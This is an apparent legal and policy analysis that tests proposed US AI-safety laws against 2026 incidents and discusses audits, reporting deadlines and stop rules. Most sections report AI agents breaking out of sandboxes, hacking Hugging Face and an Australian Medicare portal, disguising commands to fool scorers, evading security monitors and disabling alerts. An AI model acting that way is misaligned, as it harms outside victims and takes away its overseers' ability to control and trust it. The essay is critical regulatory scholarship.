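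A statute could try to avoid the uncertainty by requiring zero violations in 3,000 runs, but a better model would sometimes fail this test while a worse one passed. A model that resists once in 10,000 runs on average has about a 26% chance of failing, while one that resists once in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing. Developers can exploit this by testing many versions. If Wexcombe tests 20 versions of Teal that each resist once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. Wexcombe could then release that version and report that it had no violations in its test.

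An auditor can prevent this by checking a register in which the developer records each test before it begins. The auditor would then consider the 19 failed versions when judging the one that passed. The register would also show whether Wexcombe had repeated a test on the same version until it passed.

A confirmed violation, by contrast, is informative at any sample size. A ban could treat it as a reason to investigate and require the developer to show either that the circumstances that produced it do not occur in use or that it has fixed the fault.

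### Scoring a model that cheats

Capability triggers also depend on measurement, and a scoring decision can change the result substantially. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three estimates from the same data by scoring it differently.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
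|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

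Suppose a law required stronger security once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. If the law did not specify how to score cheating, the developer could reasonably choose the standard method and would not have to strengthen its security.

How cheating should be scored depends on what the legal trigger is for. If the trigger is meant to measure how much useful software work a model can do, cheating should count as failure, because the work remains undone. If it is meant to detect whether a model can get around its controls, finding and exploiting faults in a test environment is evidence of that ability.

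A legislature could also specify what happens when the estimate is uncertain, for example by requiring the safeguard once the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have met a 40-hour trigger even under the standard method. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for more and better tests, since a narrower interval could remove the duty. However, some less capable models would need expensive safeguards until better tests existed, and the rule would give odd results wherever the test suite was unreliable.

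METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It added that no traditional pre-release test could show whether models were merely getting better at evading monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

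## The 2026 incidents as a test of the designs

METR's June evaluation caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, but only during a test. Over the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic models got into other people's computers, and the records show how each legal design would handle a real case. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three American texts in force at the time. Both House bills date from 23 July, after most of the events, so the verdicts on them are hypothetical. The verdicts below are the author's own.

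### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared package store called Artifactory.

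Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in Artifactory and broke through it to the internet on 8 July. They then collected login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

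Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and continued anyway, because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

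### When the reporting clock would start

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

By then, OpenAI's staff had been seeing parts of the problem for eight weeks. If each sighting had counted as discovering a reportable incident, the deadlines under California's 15-day limit would have fallen on very different dates.

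| Date | What OpenAI's staff had found | Report due | State of the attack on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | 10 June | A month before it began |
| 27 June | An evaluation using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | 12 July | Under way |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of Artifactory | 20 July | Over for a week |
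| 20 July | A link to the Hugging Face break-in | 4 August | Public for two weeks |

On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took Artifactory offline, and two days later it resumed the cyber evaluations on a rebuilt version. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board at the time. A company could therefore argue that it had not "discovered" anything until the right person understood what the staff had seen. A statute could rule out that argument by counting the deadline from when an employee or a monitoring system first records the event.

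An early report might not have protected Hugging Face, because reports go to a state office under SB 53 and the developer does not have to warn a likely victim.

### Whether the break-in meets the definitions

SB 53's loss-of-control clause does not apply because nobody was hurt, but its deception clause might. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had disguised one command as another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents did this to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks, and they seldom thought about deceiving people.

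California's law counts only deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and a test scorer is arguably neither. However, METR also found agents reasoning about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's own, which fits the clause better. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym measures hacking skill. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that catastrophic risk had not increased, because its report describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

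Under the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would most likely count as "loss of control", which doesn't require an injury and has no exception for tests. The compromise of Artifactory in late June might count too, although it stayed mostly inside OpenAI's network. The only real obstacle is that the bill does not define "loss of control".

The Kill Switch Act is the hardest to apply, because it is arguable whether its exclusion for structured testing covers a model that breaks out of a test. If OpenAI could exclude the whole episode because the agents were working on test tasks throughout, the bill would not cover the incident that made it newsworthy. The U.S. House draft has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it may have been written without such a case in mind.

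Even if the exclusion did not apply, the government would have to fit the break-in to one of the bill's clauses, most likely loss of control, which requires an unintended goal. Fortune's reporting on Hugging Face's investigation quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI had said that its models were only trying to solve the evaluation. Both statements would support a defence that the models pursued the intended goal by the wrong method. But METR's evidence suggests that their goal was to get a passing score without solving the task. The government could also quote OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

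The bill covers only companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol but never the internal research model, which did most of the damage. If "such technology" means the particular system, a company could keep its riskiest models outside the law by never selling them.

A red line against breaking into computer systems would be much simpler to apply, because it would make OpenAI liable without any inquiry into goals or test conditions.

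### What the records can prove

OpenAI preserved a lot of evidence, but the two August reports differ somewhat on how reliable it is. OpenAI states that the attempts it observed to manipulate the agents' tool records did not affect the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The reports may both be right, because a log can accurately record what a tool returned even if an agent has tampered with the tool. To determine whether a forbidden event happened, an auditor would still need a record made somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as a network gateway.

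METR's investigation had limits that matter for any law that relies on outside reviewers. OpenAI agreed on the questions with METR and set the dates. It could also redact non-public information, though METR reported no undisclosed redactions that were important to its conclusions. OpenAI's response was out of scope, so METR did not judge the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and acknowledged that it would have had little ability to tell whether the model was misleading it.

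### What the process duties would have required beforehand

METR had already published an alignment assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with findings on the model's cheating, and this would have satisfied a duty to assess and publish. A rule that requires testing "before release" would never have applied to the internal research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. SB 53's rule that frameworks must cover internal use would have come closer to covering that model.

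OpenAI already had evidence about the internal model in its training records. When it reviewed them after the break-in, it found that cheating, probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had all increased during training. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour. A duty to review a sample of training records before using a model internally might have led OpenAI to find this earlier, at least if the reviewers had known what to look for. OpenAI admits that hindsight helped it improve its search methods.

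The setting of the assessment would also have mattered. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. So an assessment of the product could have looked excellent while the company ran the same models internally in a much riskier setting.

A safety case would have put more pressure on OpenAI. The main claim might have been that agents could not leave the sandbox, with a sub-claim that Artifactory gave them no route out. That sub-claim was false by 26 May, and the events of 5 July disproved it again. If the law had made the safety case lapse whenever evidence contradicted a sub-claim, OpenAI would have needed a new one before restarting on 7 July. The new case might still have passed, because OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. The agents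 then used a different one. A good challenger would have asked why fixing one flaw in a package store made another unlikely. The ExploitGym paper had also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and a challenger could have argued that this gave agents a reason to cheat. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no model has solved.

A capability trigger would have failed for a simpler reason. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and running the test caused the harm, so a rule that required stronger isolation after a high score would have taken effect too late. For dangerous capabilities of this kind, the rule has to require the isolation before the test begins, on the assumption that the model will do well.

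### The Medicare files

In June, an OpenAI agent requested information from an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

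The Australian government did not notice the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, dates it to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had logged the event by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access and 29 days after the log entry. The email went to a general inbox, where staff saw it the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the access.

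The agent broke into a government system, but this probably would not count as an incident under any of the three American texts. It would not count under SB 53 because nobody was hurt and, according to public accounts, the agent did not deceive OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of the model because it could have switched it off at any moment.

The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for tests might not apply, because training is not obviously testing, although BOL News refers to an "evaluation". But the agent was trying to look up answers, which is what OpenAI wanted it to do. The bill's example of a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes context does not fit either, because the refusal came from the portal's owner, who was neither developer nor operator. If the bill had covered the access, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two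 weeks before the email, but it would have gone to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, so Australia might still have waited.

### Misconfigured tests and tests run by others

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

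A hacking evaluation tells a model to attack a target. If the setup mistakenly lets the model reach real computers, it may have no way to tell that a target is real. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the agents recognised that the target was out of scope. Misalignment might therefore explain the Hugging Face case but not this one. A ban on breaking into systems would treat the two alike, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the victims, but a count of breaches would be a poor measure of alignment.

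Under the Kill Switch Act, Anthropic could rely on the same exclusion for structured testing that OpenAI could. SB 53 would apply only if a model had deceived Anthropic. A process duty suits this failure best. Before each cyber evaluation, the developer could have someone try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and record the result. An auditor could check that record in minutes.

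Outside evaluators also run some tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treats incidents involving the UK's AISI and the security firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act fall on developers, so neither requires an outside evaluator to report a model's misbehavior. The simplest remedy is a contract clause requiring the evaluator to report to the developer, backed by a statute that treats what the evaluator knows as known to the developer.

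### A switch that did not stop an agent

The "kill switch" that David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety employee, described could have failed because the agent blocked the command or because the switch was broken. Blocking the command would be shutdown resistance, which the Kill Switch Act would cover as sabotage of a shutdown instruction unless it happened in a test. If the switch was broken, the company failed to maintain the ability to stop its model, and under the bill it could avoid a fine by repairing the defect within 30 days.

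OpenAI's August report offers firmer evidence about stopping models. The company began containment on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the internal model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. This could happen without any model resisting, because a company can't stop a copy it has lost track of. A drill that required OpenAI to stop every copy of a named model would have revealed the gap and produced a figure that an inspector could compare from year to year.

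OpenAI has since worked on faster methods. Its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### A definition based on the victim

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act | Ban on breaking into systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possible incident | Probable incident | Disputed, because of the test exclusion | Breach |
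| Medicare files | Neither | Doubtful | Doubtful | Breach |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Neither, unless a model deceived Anthropic | Doubtful | Disputed, because of the test exclusion | Breach |
| Failed kill switch | Neither, unless someone was hurt | Possible incident | Incident if the agent interfered and it was not a test | Not relevant |

The three American texts define incidents mainly by the relationship between a model and its developer, so they handle harm to outsiders badly. The author's own draft below starts from the outsider's position.

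> *Draft definition of an intrusion incident*
>
> An intrusion incident occurs when a frontier model gains access, without the owner's permission, to a system, account or file that belongs to someone other than the model's developer. The developer shall notify the owner within 72 hours after an employee or monitoring system identifies the access, whether or not a test was under way.

This definition would cover the first three events in the table, as well as a smaller one on 13 May, when an OpenAI agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for a missing file. Reporting that event at the time would have given Hugging Face two months' warning, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed it. Like the earlier draft definitions, this one would work only alongside a duty to monitor.

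People would argue mostly about whether the agent had permission. An agent that browses the web may open a file that its owner left exposed by mistake, and the developer may not be able to tell that it was a mistake. If the definition included every such file, owners would receive thousands of trivial notices. Limiting the definition to cases where the agent had been refused access or had used someone else's credentials would eliminate most of these notices and still cover the Medicare files.

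### OpenAI's pauses as a voluntary stop rule

A stop rule requires a company to halt an activity when a defined event occurs. No American law imposed one on OpenAI in 2026, but the company stopped its own work several times.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | ExploitGym | Link to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 25 July | All training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it | The same |
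| August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, for two weeks | Safety concerns after the break-in |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| Reported on 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported September's pause, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

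OpenAI gave up enough in these decisions to make them more than a gesture, and the last went further than the laws would have required. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that exceeds its authorised scope, and a model that mostly strayed in minor ways could pass the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test. But OpenAI chose the triggers, the scope of each pause and the conditions for restarting. In September it said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition nobody outside the company could check.

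One of OpenAI's new internal rules is closer to something a legislature could copy. When a monitor raises a severe alert about a model's behaviour, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As in a safety case, doubt is a reason to pause. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, so the alert was not false. If the rule had covered it, they would have had to pause the evaluation.

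An auditor could check compliance with the rule by comparing the time each alert arrived with the time someone paused the work or dismissed the alert. Staff under pressure could still dismiss a real alert as false in the 29th minute, so the auditor would also need to re-examine a sample of alerts, including some that managers had not classed as severe.

The rule also doesn't cover restarting, which was the weak point in July. OpenAI halted its cyber evaluations after the compromise of Artifactory but resumed them within two days. A statutory version could require the developer to explain in writing how the agents got out, and to have someone outside the team attack the repaired environment before any agent returns to it.

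## Compliance, audit and enforcement so far

Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the conditions it set for its pauses. SB 53 gives California limited power to enforce the promises in a developer's published framework. Within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026, a public dispute began over whether one developer had kept its promises.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier AI framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated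 California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated this condition in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the report had clarified it. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and therefore did not require the extra safeguards.

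Autonomy was much harder to check than the cyber rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests, backed by its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI interpreted the safeguards as due only if it found that the model had autonomy, so doubt favoured release, whereas under a safety-case duty the same doubt would have counted against it.

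Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. But outsiders cannot tell from the published text how OpenAI's staff understood the rule when they planned the release. An internal memo dated before the release that applied the two-part reading would support the company. If that reading first appeared in the safety report, it would look more like an amendment, though OpenAI could still point to the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing changes.

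California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public finding either way. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may still be investigating, or may never have looked. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this kind of work.

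A legislature could settle such disputes with one sentence, and this draft is the author's own.

> *Draft clause on ambiguity*
>
> If a framework can reasonably be read in two ways, the developer shall follow the stricter reading until it publishes a correction.

An auditor would then have to decide only whether the stricter reading was reasonable, not what the company had meant. Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to correct the framework before the release or apply the safeguards. The clause would not help with a promise of "appropriate safeguards", which has no stricter reading, and it would give developers another reason to write vague promises.

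### Grading the frameworks

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained that SB 53 sets a low standard because it requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law's effect therefore depends on what companies put in their plans.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review that found Anthropic's outside reviews limited to procedure, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, because the remaining marks were for commitments that no company had fully made.

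Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which the company would stop development. It is debatable whether companies should lose marks for the missing number. Wexcombe could raise its grade by declaring that it accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe a year, although no test could show whether it was keeping to that limit. The missing stopping point is more telling, because a company could easily name one and would find it hard to back out later.

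These grades are for documents, which may not match what companies do in practice. A company with a thin framework may have careful engineers, and the mining study found well-designed safety systems that had been reduced to paperwork.

### Companies loosen their promises

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

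OpenAI had used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. By summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that regularly rates nine leading AI companies, was warning that many of them were quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to KQED.

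If one company stops and its competitors carry on, one of them may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But if two companies are level and each has promised to pause only when ahead, neither pauses, however worried they are. If a statute applied the same stopping condition to every developer, American companies could no longer use each other as a reason to continue, though they could still point to foreign rivals.

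SB 53 does not prevent companies from backing away from their pledges, and gives California only a published record of each time they do. A dropped pledge also does not show how a company will behave, since OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 when no law required it to.

### No report due on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in was the first large test of SB 53's incident reporting, and it led to no report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reached nearly the same conclusion. It found that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth, deception against the developer, was possible, but LawAI thought it far from clear that the break-in met every part of the definition.

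Snow's view is not a court ruling, and METR's findings about agents evading OpenAI's security checks give some reason to doubt it. But a developer's lawyers will probably rely on Snow's view the next time a model breaks into someone else's computers without hurting anybody.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the law's narrowness on the governor's veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, later asked for a stronger law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

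That wording starts from the victim, unlike most of the American definitions. It would probably have covered both the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare files. It also applies during tests, where SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act are weakest. But OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor for such conduct, so a developer that monitored well and still had a break-in would have complied.

Stricter rules may also suit OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, on the danger of a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would find monitoring harder to afford. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would address much of his concern about smaller developers.

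### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on stopping a public nuisance. Under California law, a public nuisance is one that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

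The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention SB 53. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describe the state's claims without mentioning it either. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another statute.

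In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the Associated Press, Bonta's evidence includes an October 2026 OpenAI report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

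In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing let agents into other people's systems, and that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state is worried about harm to power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. None of the accounts describes an agent damaging any of these, so the court may have to decide how much risk of such damage amounts to a nuisance.

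The state had several likely reasons to rely on general law.

| | SB 53 | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct it covers | Breaking the published framework, failing to report an incident, or making false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | Unfair or misleading business conduct of any kind, and conduct that endangers the community |
| Need for catastrophic risk | Built into most of the duties | None |
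| What the state can win | Up to $1 million per violation | Orders to change conduct, repayment of gains, and $2,500 per violation |
| Awkward fact for the state | Its own emergency office saw no reportable incident | No specific rule told OpenAI how to contain its agents |

The court orders probably matter most. A fine of $1 million is negligible for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models could affect its research directly. The judge would then have to decide how strong a sandbox should be, with far less technical help than a specialist regulator would have.

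The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation it proves. If each incident is one violation, 80 incidents would cost them 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. If each misled customer is one violation, a million customers would cost them $5 billion.

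OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "known incidents", but OpenAI's statement does not show that all of them were attacks on outsiders. Some could be as minor as an agent reaching a server it should not have.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General.

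The point about other laboratories is a weak answer to the deception claim, because the escape of a rival's agents does not affect whether OpenAI's statements about its own sandboxes were true. It is a better answer to the nuisance claim, where a court weighing harm against social value may ask whether anyone knows how to do this research more safely. But much of the state's case concerns ordinary failures, such as ignoring warnings for weeks, that could have been avoided without solving alignment. At his press conference, Bonta stated the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

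A private suit filed four days earlier avoids the objection by naming the rivals too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and argue that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its systems. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but private plaintiffs can seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law if they show that the conduct cost them money or property.

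Florida had already relied on general law in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. These laws predate any definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", so the states do not need to prove what a model intended.

No court has ruled on California's claims. If the state wins, much of the evidence will have come from OpenAI itself, which has published more about its failures than any other company. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose misaligned behaviour even when its significance was uncertain, and its rivals' lawyers may now advise against making the same promise. Disclosing little is also legally risky. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted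 messages, and his office told the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, that it still does not know the full scope of the problem.

The suit also gives the process documents a use that SB 53's drafters may not have planned. Even if nobody enforces a framework under SB 53, it is still a public statement about safety that a state can compare with what the company did. This helps the public only while companies continue to make specific statements.

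### What an audit can deliver now

An audit could find weaknesses that would otherwise come to light in a lawsuit, after something has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At level 4, verification is continuous and strong enough to withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers. Level 2, which involves deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, is its near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

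The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why access matters. Each row below adds to the access in the row above.

| What the reviewer can examine | What the reviewer could establish |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the framework can reasonably be read in two ways |
| Release records and interviews | Which reading OpenAI's staff used before the release |
| The model and the substitute tests | Whether the tests support the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy |
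| Logs of the model at work | Whether it worked autonomously for long periods in practice |

The Midas Project could review only the published documents. A compliance review would normally include the release records, which might have settled the dispute over wording. Judging the autonomy claim requires technical staff and time with the model, and is partly a question of adequacy.

Homewood and colleagues set out the choices that a company or legislature has to make about such reviews: who does them, what the reviewers may see, how they assess compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the reviews take place. They combine the options into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. For alignment, the timing and the effect on release may matter most. A yearly review could arrive after several model releases, and a team with a launch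 date has little reason to wait for findings that don't have to delay a release.

The supply of auditors is another limit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the audit duty that legislators later dropped from SB 53 had a delayed start to give a "nascent industry" time to grow.

How auditors are paid will become an urgent question when the Illinois audits begin in 2028. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors misreported pollution even though each client provided only a small part of their income. AI auditors would have far fewer clients. If a firm audits four frontier developers that pay equal fees, an angry developer can take away a quarter of its income by leaving. Paying auditors from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would remove that threat and make it easier to offer the high salaries needed to keep auditors from leaving for the companies they audit.

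### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI, agreed to in November, is an early example.

An embedded team can notice what a short visit would miss. METR's and Redwood's investigators had six days at OpenAI and an agreed list of questions. A team that had been there since May could have seen staff discover agents on the Artifactory message board, watched how managers responded and asked why the evaluation was continuing. It could also have sampled the models' ordinary work.

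Evaluators are also more likely to be captured the longer they share an office with the people they assess. Like the inspectors in American meat plants, they may be unable to judge whether what they see is good enough. Rotating the teams every year would reduce the risk of capture, but each new team would need weeks to learn the company's systems.

A statute could turn the companies' promises into a duty with a few checkable terms. It could require developers to let evaluators attend incident meetings and to log every refusal of access with a reason, and it could allow evaluators to take urgent concerns to the regulator without the company's permission. An auditor could check the log by asking evaluators what access they had requested. The right to go to the regulator matters most, because evaluators who could only write a report months later could not have stopped the July evaluation.

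### The White House accord

On 4 September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, asked the leading AI companies to establish an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). On 29 September the White House announced its own accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*.

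The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms resemble those of financial reporting, where a company keeps internal controls, a board committee supervises them and an outside firm checks the accounts. Financial auditors, however, work from detailed accounting standards and face liability for careless work. An AI auditor under the accord has no comparable standard for alignment. Two auditors could look at Teal's four deleted log entries in 500 tests and disagree on whether the controls had worked, with no written rule to settle the question.

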